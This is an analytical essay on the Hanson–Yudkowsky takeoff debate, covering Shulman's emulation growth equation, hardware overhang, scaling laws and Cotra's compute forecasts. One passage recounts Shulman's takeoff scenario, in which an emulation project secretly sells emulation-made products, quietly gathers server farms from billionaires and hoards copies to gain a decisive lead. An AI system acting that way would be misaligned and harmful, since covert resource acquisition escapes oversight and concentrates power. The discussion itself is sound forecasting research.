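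Once emulations were cheap, firms could add skilled workers as fast as they could get computers to run them. Some of those workers would improve the emulations and others would design better chips, and the world economy would grow faster. Hanson expected growth to settle at a new, faster rate, because people would make the easy improvements first. He allowed that even faster growth, or some ultimate limit, might follow within a few years.

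Shulman doubted that leaks would stop one project from pulling ahead of the others. He argued that copies of one carefully chosen person would start with identical aims, so a project could staff itself with millions of researchers who had no wish to leave or sell its secrets. Hanson replied that twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

The argument came up again in 2011, when an audience member asked whether brains running twenty times faster would give one place a sudden lead. Hanson said that if no team could run its emulations more cheaply than the others, the economy would grow faster, but no one place would win. Yudkowsky cited an analysis by Shulman in which a team whose emulations ran 10% faster soon controlled the whole market. He then conceded the point "in real life", recalling a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the inefficient ones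 took ten years to go out of business.

### Old methods on cheaper machines

Hanson gave computing power a larger role than his posts about tools and knowledge suggest. On 3 July 2011, shortly after the live debate, he listed five reasons to think powerful insights into mental architecture are rare. One was that most AI successes come when hardware is cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously". He credited most of the big recent successes to better ways of combining many small contributions, and cited Watson, the IBM program that had just won *Jeopardy!*. He predicted that the abilities of future superintelligences would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", and that new architecture would add only a little.

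In 2011 Hanson named hardware as a main source of machine ability, and in his 2008 scenario its price helped determine when emulations could earn a wage. But he did not expect it to put one project ahead. He wrote that every competing AI team would enjoy the advantages of silicon over biological brains, so cheaper computers would move them all forward together. He gave no formula in these posts for how the amount of hardware affects the pace of research.

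### Shulman's equation

Shulman's guest post, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", appeared on the same day as Hanson's scenario. It starts at the point where an emulation costs less to run than it can earn. The project can then run another copy of one of its own engineers for less than the cost of hiring one. That copy can study at high speed and then be copied itself. Shulman concluded that the limit on further progress was no longer the supply of experts "but simply computing hardware on which to run emulations".

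He defined three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving the design. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing hardware that the project has, which he held fixed in the short run. The efficiency level, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on s. Together they give

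ds/dt = h·e(s)

If a project has 1,000 units of hardware and each runs five researchers, it adds 5,000 researcher-years to s every year. As the design improves, each unit runs more researchers and s rises faster.

Shulman did not choose a formula for e(s). A simple one is e(s) = s^p, where p measures how much efficiency improves as research accumulates. Each doubling of s multiplies efficiency by about 1.4 when p is 0.5, by 2 when p is 1, and by about 2.8 when p is 1.5. If s starts at 1, the solutions are

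s = (1 + h·t/2)² for p = 0.5

s = exp(h·t) for p = 1

s = 1/(1 − h·t/2)² for p = 1.5

| p | Time for s to reach 100, with h = 1 | Time for s to reach 100, with h = 10 | Pattern of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 1.8 | Each doubling takes longer than the last |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.46 | Every doubling takes the same time |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.18 | Doublings get shorter, and s becomes infinite at h·t = 2 |

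Every time in the column for h = 10 is a tenth of the corresponding time for h = 1. To see why, let τ = h·t, which measures time in units that shrink as hardware grows. The equation becomes

ds/dτ = e(s)

and h has disappeared. A project with ten times as much hardware goes through exactly the same stages in a tenth of the time. Hardware only changes the clock, and whether growth explodes depends on e(s).

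Shulman made a stronger claim for hardware. He wrote that steady doubling needs a very specific e(s), which differs for each value of h. With much less hardware, improvement would "slow to a crawl", and with ten times more there would be an "immediate explosion of improvement in software". But if e(s) = c·s, where c is a constant, growth is a steady doubling on any amount of hardware. His claim that each h needs a different function holds only for a particular doubling time. Doubling once a year, for example, requires c = 0.69/h. With c unchanged, ten times the hardware would cut the doubling time to about five weeks, and growth would still be an ordinary exponential. Shulman also suggested that diminishing returns might cancel the gains on a small hardware base, while positive feedback would outweigh diminishing returns on a large one. In his equation, diminishing returns depend only on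 e(s), so they set in at the same value of s whatever the amount of hardware.

How long takeoff takes in calendar time depends heavily on the project's hardware. Suppose the project has already used 10,000 researcher-years, and its hardware can at first run 1,000 emulated researchers. One unit of time in the h = 1 column is then ten years, and a hundredfold increase in s takes 180 years for p = 0.5 and 18 years for p = 1.5. If a government gives the project enough hardware for a million emulated researchers, the same increase takes 66 days for p = 0.5 and less than a week for p = 1.5. To regulators, rivals and chipmakers, 66 days would look like an explosion even though each doubling took longer than the last.

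Hardware can decide between a fizzle and an explosion only if the equation has a term that does not speed up with hardware, and Shulman included no such term. If s meant usable knowledge, for example, and part of it went out of date as the design changed, the equation could be ds/dt = h·s^1.5 − 2s. Starting from s = 1, knowledge would then shrink with h = 1 and explode with h = 10.

Human researchers also work at a pace that does not depend on the project's computers. If they add H researcher-years per year, then

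ds/dt = H + h·e(s)

and, in hardware time, ds/dτ = H/h + e(s). Hardware no longer cancels out, because it sets the balance between people and machines. People do most of the research until h·e(s) exceeds H, and more hardware brings that moment forward. Take p = 1 and H = 10. With h = 1 the emulations do one-eleventh of the research at the start, and s reaches 100 at time 2.3. With h = 10 they do half of it at the start, and s reaches 100 at time 0.39. Ten times the hardware now makes progress about six times as fast. The human contribution stays constant while that of the emulations grows, so e(s) still determines whether growth eventually explodes. Modellers in the 2020s use an equation of the same form to study whether better software alone could drive takeoff.

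Much of Shulman's post is about how a project would get the hardware. A government could hand over a large share of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of copies at human speed. A private firm could sell music, games and books that its emulations had made at high speed, without revealing where they came from. It could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled server farms. Shulman thought governments would seize the technology if they learned of it.

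### Hanson's objection from opportunity cost

Hanson called this a "basic economic confusion". He argued that a project that makes emulations cheaply will earn profits, but that those profits won't give it an advantage in making emulations cheaper still, because anyone else with money can also pay for research. When Yudkowsky pointed out that the project could use its own emulations for that research, Hanson replied that this would still cost the project the money it could get by selling or renting them.

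Suppose a copy of an engineer costs $50,000 a year to run and rents for $200,000. If the project keeps the copy for its own research, it gives up $200,000, which is what a rival would pay to hire it. Hanson added that if firms gained much by buying from themselves at cost, they would form large cooperatives. In practice, conglomerates are usually less efficient than the smaller firms they could split into.

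Yudkowsky answered that many companies keep their source code private and sell services instead. Shulman argued that the only project with a cost-effective design would get a far higher return on its research than anyone else. Selling the technology would end its sole control of the design, so it would do better to keep its monopoly for a while and improve what it had. James Miller, the debate's other guest author, replied that a rival with good long-term prospects could raise all the money it wanted on the capital markets. Shulman accepted this only where lenders could trust that they would be repaid, and he doubted that any court could enforce a debt against a project that had succeeded.

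Hanson's objection holds if rivals can rent the leading project's emulations on an open market. But he expected regulators and customers to take months or years to accept emulations. Until then, the project would lose little income by assigning nearly all its copies to research, and rivals could not hire them. How much it gained from the delay would depend on h and e(s). With a million emulated researchers, even the slowest of the three cases above takes only about two months.

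### When the software comes late

In October 2010 Shulman and Sandberg presented a paper on a software-limited singularity, which Sandberg (2010) summarised in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*. They found that better hardware had clearly improved AI performance in chess, text processing and computer vision, but in many fields the link was weak, and better software often brought bigger jumps. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

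Sandberg suggested that AI progress depended on rare inventions that arrive one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot match a thousand people working for ten years, because researchers need the results of one experiment to design the next. Progress would then be slow and hard to predict, while computers kept getting cheaper.

If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as somebody can afford a big enough machine, and there will be little spare computing power to run more copies. In his guest post, Miller described a case like this, in which a group with $300 million might rent about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand off-peak hours to prove that it had made an emulation. The emulation might think at a tenth of human speed. Sandberg concluded that an intelligence explosion that began this way would at first grow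 only as fast as the supply of hardware.

If software limits AI progress, hardware will be good enough long before the software exists. If the price of computing halves every two years and the software is written twenty years after the hardware was good enough, a budget that once bought just enough hardware will buy about a thousand times as much. That is enough to run a thousand copies of the AI or, as Salamon (2011) pointed out, to run one at far more than human speed. Sandberg thought this hardware overhang made a rapid and sharp explosion possible. Someone who is pessimistic about software should therefore expect a late, sudden takeoff. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth one.

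In Shulman's 2008 equation, if AI arrives late, h is large from the first day. This supports the claim that late takeoffs are faster, whatever the form of e(s), provided that the first program does not need most of the hardware then in existence. The claim that early takeoffs are gradual also requires the assumption that AI research improves efficiency slowly, in which case an early AI would grow only at the pace of new hardware. With p = 1.5, research explodes even on a fixed and modest amount of hardware, because better software keeps increasing the number of researchers that hardware can run.

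Sandberg thought that a late, sharp takeoff would be dangerous because there would be little time to make the AIs safe and a strong temptation to be first. He considered slowing Moore's law on purpose, but asked who would want to do that. He preferred speeding up research on brain scanning, in the hope that emulations would arrive while computers were still barely good enough to run them. That plan could also fail if neuroscience turned out to be the slow step, because computing power would keep growing in the meantime and emulations would arrive with a hardware overhang too.

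## What evidence made compute the central variable?

In 2008 researchers could use extra computing power to make a chess program stronger, but they had few ways of using it to improve a learning system. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, gives the example of the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how customers would rate films. The winning entry of 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models of about half a dozen kinds. According to Yudkowsky, training one large model instead was not a good option because wider neural networks helped little at the time and deeper ones did not work, so nobody had "a standard way to dump massively more compute into something" and get better results. Over the following 15 years researchers found such a method, measured how much it improved results, and began to base forecasts on those measurements.

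### From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

A neural network is a program containing many numbers, called parameters, which an algorithm adjusts during training to reduce the network's errors on examples. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a network called AlexNet in a contest to recognise objects in photographs, and it won by a wide margin. They had trained it for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that were designed for video games and do many simple calculations at once.

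OpenAI later estimated that training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, assuming that each chip ran at a third of its maximum speed of about 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second. Counting the operations in the network gave nearly the same figure. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) graphed similar estimates for well-known results. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would have grown sevenfold. The largest run on the graph produced AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

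Cheaper and faster chips explain only part of the growth in compute. Most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and organisations being willing to pay for them, according to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a longer version of the analysis. This version also goes back to 1959 and shows compute doubling about every two years before 2012.

OpenAI tracked compute because, of the three drivers of AI progress it named (algorithms, data and compute), it thought only compute was easy to count. It chose to measure the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the size of a data centre, as the number "most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are". The graph showed how much compute each system used but not how good the system was, so it did not test that correlation.

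OpenAI also listed important results that had needed little compute. One was the transformer, the network design used in most later language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Training it took about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, some 15 times as much as AlexNet. An automated search for network designs from the same period used at least 200 times as much as the transformer. The transformer let developers spend enormous amounts of compute on language, but discovering it took little. It looks a lot like what Yudkowsky meant by an insight.

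In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) warned that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable. The record for training compute did stall for a while. If AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, it used about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 2017. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used a similar amount, around 10²³ FLOP.

### Sutton's lesson from seventy years of AI

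The most widely quoted argument for compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Sutton claimed that general methods that use computation beat methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin". He thought researchers miss this because they plan as if their computation were fixed. Over the few years of a project, adding human knowledge is then the obvious way to improve a system, but over a somewhat longer period computation becomes much cheaper, and a simple method that can use all of it overtakes the one built on human knowledge.

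Sutton drew his evidence from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more calculation beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two kinds of method that keep improving as computation grows. He agreed with Hanson that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, but unlike Hanson he concluded that developers should build machines that can discover this content, and stop entering it by hand as Lenat did with Cyc.

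"The Bitter Lesson" relies on examples Sutton picked and gives no measurements. Search and learning are human ideas too, and he acknowledged that modern vision systems still have some built-in structure, such as convolution (applying the same small filter across a whole image). His explanation also depends on computation getting cheaper. By OpenAI's figures, though, growth in training compute since 2012 has come more from higher spending and parallel hardware than from falling prices, so the lesson has held partly because companies chose to act on it.

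### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that relates a network's performance to its size, training data or compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted such equations to transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

They measured performance by loss. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, averaged over a lot of text. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. When the network has the best size for its budget and enough data, the loss L depends on the training compute C as follows:

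L = (K / C)^0.050

The constant K is about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but this value depends on how the researchers split text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent measures how quickly performance improves with more compute.

By this formula, a model trained with 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP has a loss of about 3.0. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, reducing it to 2.67. The model then typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 7% instead of 5%. The next tenfold increase again cuts the loss by 11%, to 2.38. To halve the loss, a developer needs 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

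These returns are poor but regular. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude (powers of ten) in compute, so a developer could train small models, fit the curve, and estimate the loss of a far larger model before paying for it. No comparable method existed for estimating how much a new idea would help. The shape of the network also mattered little. A network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers. But that result covers only variations on one design, so it isn't evidence about how a different design would perform.

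### The correction of 2022

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget between a larger network and more training text, and they advised putting most of it into size. For ten times the compute, they recommended about 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3 and several later models followed this pattern, with 175 to 530 billion parameters and roughly 300 billion training tokens each.

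For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so with ten times the compute, both should rise about 3.2-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the parameters and normally falls during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule for every model, and readings taken partway through a long schedule made short training runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules.

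Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with about the same FLOP as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Because Chinchilla was smaller, it also took much less compute to run.

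Their formula for loss differs from the earlier one in having a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The other terms shrink as the network and the data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two large training runs to check the rule against, and the fit is less exact than they reported. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed their confidence intervals. The original interval for the exponent that links network size to compute ran from 0.454 to 0.455, although Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods gave 0.49 and 0.50.

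The correction supports both sides of the argument about whether compute or ideas drive progress. Compute still predicted the loss, but a better idea about how to use it produced a clearly better model without using more FLOP.

### From loss to abilities

Scaling laws predict a language model's loss, but people buy models for the tasks they can do. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every standard text collection that Hoffmann and colleagues used to compare them, yet it did worse in 4 of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. A developer could not have used either formula to predict which subjects would improve.

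*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Gwern, 2022) suggests why a model's average loss is only loosely linked to its abilities. Knowing facts helps a model predict many next tokens, while reasoning correctly or following an instruction helps only occasionally. A model should therefore memorise an enormous number of facts before it gains much from learning to reason, and learning to reason may barely lower its average loss.

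Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, had championed the scaling hypothesis, the idea that simple networks become more generally intelligent as developers give them more parameters, data and compute. This goes beyond the scaling laws, because someone can accept that models improve smoothly with scale and still doubt that more scale will lead to general intelligence. Two years after GPT-3, Gwern judged that "the curves have not bent" and expected larger models to show new abilities, though he thought people might not find out what those were. He correctly predicted that scaled-up models would generate convincing video. He also expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let people use their models directly, but ChatGPT was released within months. He expected that large models would easily keep learning after release, but in 2025 he noted that nobody had put this into practice.

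Gwern also found old papers with the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data, but too little compute to make it work. Competitors had overtaken them by adjusting an established design. He concluded that the bitter lesson "is bitter for both sides", since a good idea can fail for lack of hardware.

### Cotra's forecast in FLOP

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, drafted a report that used compute to forecast "transformative AI", roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when someone would be able to afford it.

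For the first question, Cotra used the human brain as proof that some amount of compute is enough. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that a brain's "training" can be interpreted in several ways, so she used six estimates, which she called biological anchors. The lifetime anchor counts the compute a brain performs while it grows up, with a median estimate of about 10²⁸ FLOP. The evolution anchor counts the compute all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Three anchors assume a neural network with as many parameters as the brain would need, and differ in how long one training example lasts, from seconds to years. The last bases the network's size on the human genome. Cotra gave the six anchors a combined probability of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that all were too low. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that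 the combined estimate spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

For the second question, Cotra projected three trends: the falling price of compute, rising spending on the largest training runs, and improving algorithmic efficiency. She assumed better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. According to *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), her report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, called it the most informative forecast he knew, but considered its many assumptions a weakness.

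The growth rate of effective compute turned out to matter more than the brain-based estimate of how much compute was needed. Suppose transformative AI needs 10¹² times the effective compute of GPT-3. Closing that gap takes about 22 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by only one or two years.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) draws on John Crox's comparison of the assumptions in Cotra's Bio Anchors report with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, because physical compute in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency grew 3.0-fold, where she had assumed about 1.3-fold. She had warned that she spent the least time on algorithmic efficiency. Her main source for it was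 a study of how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, which presents that study, also mentions much faster progress in translation, where the transformer surpassed a system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute. That is equivalent to the compute needed halving about every six months.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

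Yudkowsky rejected the method in an essay written as an imaginary conversation with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others who had forecast AI from biology. He argued that the date AI arrives depends on how much hardware exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph, so he thought that forecasters who worked out the brain's FLOP were studying what was easy to measure rather than what would tell them the date.

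Yudkowsky also doubted that brains and machines use compute in comparable ways. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons obviously use energy differently. He thought the difference in how they use compute would be just as obvious to people who understood how either a brain or a future AI uses it.

His main objection was to the efficiency term, which assumed that algorithms halve the compute needed for a task every two or three years. He expected the makers of human-level AI to use an "algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way", not a faster version of the method behind Cotra's compute estimate. He argued that if her assumption held, someone with the techniques of 2006 and about fifty times the compute should be able to match any result of 2021. He found this absurd,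 because researchers in 2006 could hardly train deep networks at all. A steady halving doesn't account for ideas that make a task possible for the first time.

Yudkowsky suggested a different way to use the anchors for anyone who insisted on them. People who knew nothing about minds would need enough compute to repeat evolution, while people who knew everything might need no more than one brain uses. Each gain in knowledge lowers the requirement towards that of one brain, and he thought deep learning's training method had already lowered it by ten orders of magnitude. He expected AI sooner than Cotra forecast.

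In her report, Cotra did not assume that developers would use deep learning to build transformative AI. She reasoned that once one route becomes affordable, somebody will probably take it or a cheaper one. The cost of training a brain-sized network is therefore a soft upper limit on the cost of transformative AI, and a new method would only bring the date forward. Her efficiency trend included only steady gains, not breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible.

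The main disagreement was over whether a scaled-up network would become generally intelligent. If it never does, an upper limit is useless, and Yudkowsky thought it probably would not. He guessed that the GPT design, scaled to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about what he expected of GPT-4. Defenders of the report thought that something close to the existing designs, with decades of further work, was a strong candidate for general intelligence.

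Looking back in 2026, Alexander sided mostly with Cotra on method, because no new paradigm had arrived and progress had stayed measurable in effective compute. He credited Yudkowsky with being right that AI would come well before 2050. Yudkowsky had allowed that this could happen either because something replaced deep learning or because deep learning succeeded quickly, and the second happened. That outcome supports Cotra's approach, but the anchors remain untested because nobody yet knows how much compute transformative AI takes. Alexander admitted that their apparent success might be luck.

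Effective compute also has the advantage of being hard to refute, because modellers can express almost any improvement as a multiplier once they have seen it. Yudkowsky complained that they could not have known the multiplier beforehand, and the forecast did go wrong on that term. Later modellers kept the concept but changed the numbers. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's takeoff model adopted Cotra's method of estimating how much compute human-level AI would need.

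### Compute after 2024

If physical compute in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, it was still doubling about every six and a half months. That is slower than in the years after AlexNet but several times faster than Moore's law. Until about 2024, most of this compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The scaling laws describe this stage.

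GPT-5, the flagship model OpenAI released in August 2025, appears to be an exception to the upward trend in training compute. Epoch AI estimated that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI has not published either figure, so this is an inference from outside the company.

Developers had begun to use compute in other ways. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, and a curve fitted to text prediction cannot be used to estimate what the model will learn from them. Developers also found that a model answers hard questions better if it first writes out a long chain of reasoning. Around 2024, the length of task that AI systems could complete began to rise faster,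 which Alexander links to this change. He did not count the change as the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected, but it is at least a milder case of what Yudkowsky described, since the new systems use compute differently from the network whose compute needs Cotra had estimated.

Inference can easily use more compute than training. By the formulas in Kaplan and colleagues, a model with N parameters needs about 6N FLOP for each token it trains on and about 2N for each token it processes afterwards. Inference has therefore used as much compute as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For Chinchilla, that is 4.2 trillion tokens. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning reaches that point after fewer answers, because an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about a hundred times as much compute as one of 100.

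The 2022 rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model. Many developers therefore now train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends. This takes more training compute than the rule would need for the same loss, but the smaller model takes less compute each time someone uses it. With enough use, the savings are larger than the extra training compute.

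Training compute still roughly indicates a project's size, but it no longer reliably predicts which models are more capable. The same trained model can do well or badly on a problem depending on how long it is allowed to reason, and two models trained with equal compute can differ because one used more of it for reinforcement learning. A modeller can keep using a single number by saying that GPT-5 had more effective compute than GPT-4.5 because its methods were better. But the evidence for that claim is GPT-5's test results, so the number can't be used to predict them.

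OpenAI pointed out in 2018 that companies already used most of their neural-network compute to run models. At that time, using more compute this way let them serve more customers. Now it can also improve the answers, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to choose between training a better model, letting the current one think for longer, and running more copies of it.

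## Which 2008 predictions has the record favoured?

Nobody can yet say whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was right about takeoff, but they also made claims about questions that could be settled sooner, such as whether Cyc would work and whether AI systems would share what they learned. In 2023 a reader went through their collected debate and scored the claims for which there was evidence by then. For each claim, the reader asked whether the following 15 years would have been more surprising to someone who believed Yudkowsky or to someone who believed Hanson.

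| Claim | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc is a promising approach | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| AI will arrive before emulations | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AI systems will share learned content easily | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Developers will share better algorithms easily | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Powerful AI needs a great deal of compute | No | More than Yudkowsky thought | Hanson |
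| AI needs the knowledge humanity has built up | Not much | Yes | Unclear |
| Simple designs will work across many fields | Yes, by his later account | No, by Yudkowsky's account | Unclear |
| A few big insights will be enough | Yes | No | Leans to Hanson, but unclear |

Overall, the scorer put Hanson slightly ahead, or level if Cyc counts for a lot.

In 2008, when Yudkowsky posted a list of Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009, many of which were failing, Hanson commented that scoring them properly would require a probability for each item and a rival forecast of the same items. Asking whether Hanson or Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened supplies the rival forecast. But neither of them attached probabilities to most of his own 2008 claims, so a scorer has to guess how confident each was.

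### Cyc and emulations

Today's leading AI systems do far more than Lenat's Cyc can, and they don't use its knowledge, which Hanson had thought serious projects might import. The company behind Cyc still had customers in 2023 and advertised that people can audit Cyc's reasoning, which is harder with a neural network. In the 2011 live debate, Hanson said it had never been clear how much knowledge Cyc would need, and Yudkowsky answered that Lenat's view had been "incrementally more and more falsified". Days later, Hanson conceded that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

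This is Yudkowsky's most clearly supported prediction, but the evidence counts only against entering knowledge by hand. A machine may still need an enormous amount of knowledge.

Emulations are further off than AI, as Yudkowsky expected. The scorer gave him little credit for this because both men were very unsure about dates. In 2008, Hanson estimated two to six decades, which means 2028 at the earliest.

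### What AI systems share

The record clearly favours Hanson on shared algorithms. He expected developers to converge on common standards, while Yudkowsky found it hard to imagine any two of the designs he saw at conferences on general AI exchanging knowledge. Most developers have since settled on neural networks, very often the transformer. An improvement to the transformer can help with speech, images and text, and rival laboratories can use it as soon as they learn of it.

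The record on learned content is harder to judge. Developers reuse parts of trained networks in new systems, and they can easily connect a language model to an image model. They can also average the parameters of two networks to get a working network that combines both, but this usually requires that the two began from the same starting parameters and went through the same early training. Two language models that separate companies trained from scratch can't be merged this way. One can learn from the other's written answers, but this doesn't copy the knowledge directly.

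Yudkowsky had allowed for some of this. His post of 3 December 2008 made a possible exception for AIs of the same family designed to trade content. He also noted that as computing power gets cheaper, it becomes easier to share the raw data and learn everything again. Developers often do this, training each new model from scratch and discarding the old one. Some readers of the 2023 scoring would therefore have given him this point.

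### How much compute a mind needs

The best-known evidence against Yudkowsky is his guess that a human-level mind might run on a 2008 desktop, but his post of 7 December 2008 is more damaging. In it he listed five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. The first was to work out how many operations a brain performs each second, buy a supercomputer that can match it, and run the best neural networks on it. The third was to type in a huge number of common-sense facts, as Lenat was doing. He compared such plans to hitting the problem with "a really big rock".

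Yudkowsky conceded that copying the brain or rerunning evolution would eventually work, given enough resources, but he did not concede this for neural networks on a supercomputer. Of the five plans, the neural network plan comes closest to what developers later did, while the one that resembles Cyc failed. He rejected both for the same reason, so he could not have used that reason to tell which would work.

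Hanson deserves credit on compute mostly for his 2011 remark about old methods succeeding on cheaper hardware. AlexNet fits this well, because its makers invented none of its main ingredients and used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. But Hanson said much less about compute in his 2008 posts, and in the live debate, only days before the remark, he said that "pure computation isn't, in our world, that big an advantage" in innovation. He also credited the big recent successes to combining many small contributions, which describes AlexNet poorly. He was closer to the truth than Yudkowsky, but he did not forecast that companies would multiply training compute hundreds of thousands of times.

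Yudkowsky's defenders point out that running a trained model takes far less compute than training it. By the formulas in the previous section, a 2008 desktop performing 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second would take about 600,000 years to train Chinchilla. The desktop would not have enough memory to run the trained model, but if it did, it would process each token in about five seconds. A model with a tenth as many parameters would take half a second. On this view, the search for the right program takes far more compute than thinking does, which is roughly what Yudkowsky claimed.

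But the models that fitted on an ordinary computer in 2023 were much weaker than the largest ones, and a model with fixed parameters does not keep learning from experience as a person does. Yudkowsky's guess was about a mind as capable as a human's, and learning is a large part of what makes people capable. Even if such a mind took little compute to run, working out how to build it would still be hard. In his scenario a small project does this through insight, but so far developers have relied on compute.

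He also wrote that it would count against him "to some degree" if programmers smoothly improved an AI that could barely modify itself until it matched an average person. Language models up to the mid-2020s improved in much this way.

### Content, generality and big insights

In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view. Players had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program used none of it yet played better than any earlier version. Hanson thought this was weak evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to improve quickly without much content. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players can't see everything their opponent does, began by imitating human games. Language models, the broadest systems, depend most on human content, since developers train them on a large share of everything people have written.

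Hanson and Yudkowsky each described part of how language models acquire knowledge. Hanson said that machines would have to inherit big chunks of human knowledge, and language models do. In 2011, Yudkowsky described an AI that "sucks a lot of information off the Internet" and absorbs it very quickly, which is something like what language models do. Neither described a training run that needs a building full of chips to absorb that information.

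Yudkowsky's best argument about generality compared a mind to an economy. An economy that can make toasters can also make light bulbs, because both depend on the same mines, factories and skills. In the same way, he wrote, an AI that could do biology research about as well as a person would have to be able to learn many other jobs. By contrast, he thought Hanson expected many specialised AIs to match people collectively without any single AI doing so, though he warned that he might be misrepresenting Hanson.

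Language models support Yudkowsky here. One network can write code, translate and answer questions about law, though nobody built a separate module for each. Yudkowsky later said he had told Hanson during the debate that people design cars without a special brain area for it. The scorer could not find this argument in the collection. It does contain the argument about toasters, but that concerns how many things a mind can do, and a mind that can do many things might still have a very complicated design.

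In 2021 Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out to be further from Hanson's position than his own 2008 position was. He was surprised by how little complexity a system needs before it begins to generalise, and by how quickly such systems improve with more compute. He concluded that rapid progress does not require recursive self-improvement if scaling alone can bring a system to interesting levels of ability, a conclusion that weakens his own 2008 case. AI might then spend some time at an impressive but not superhuman level before any foom begins.

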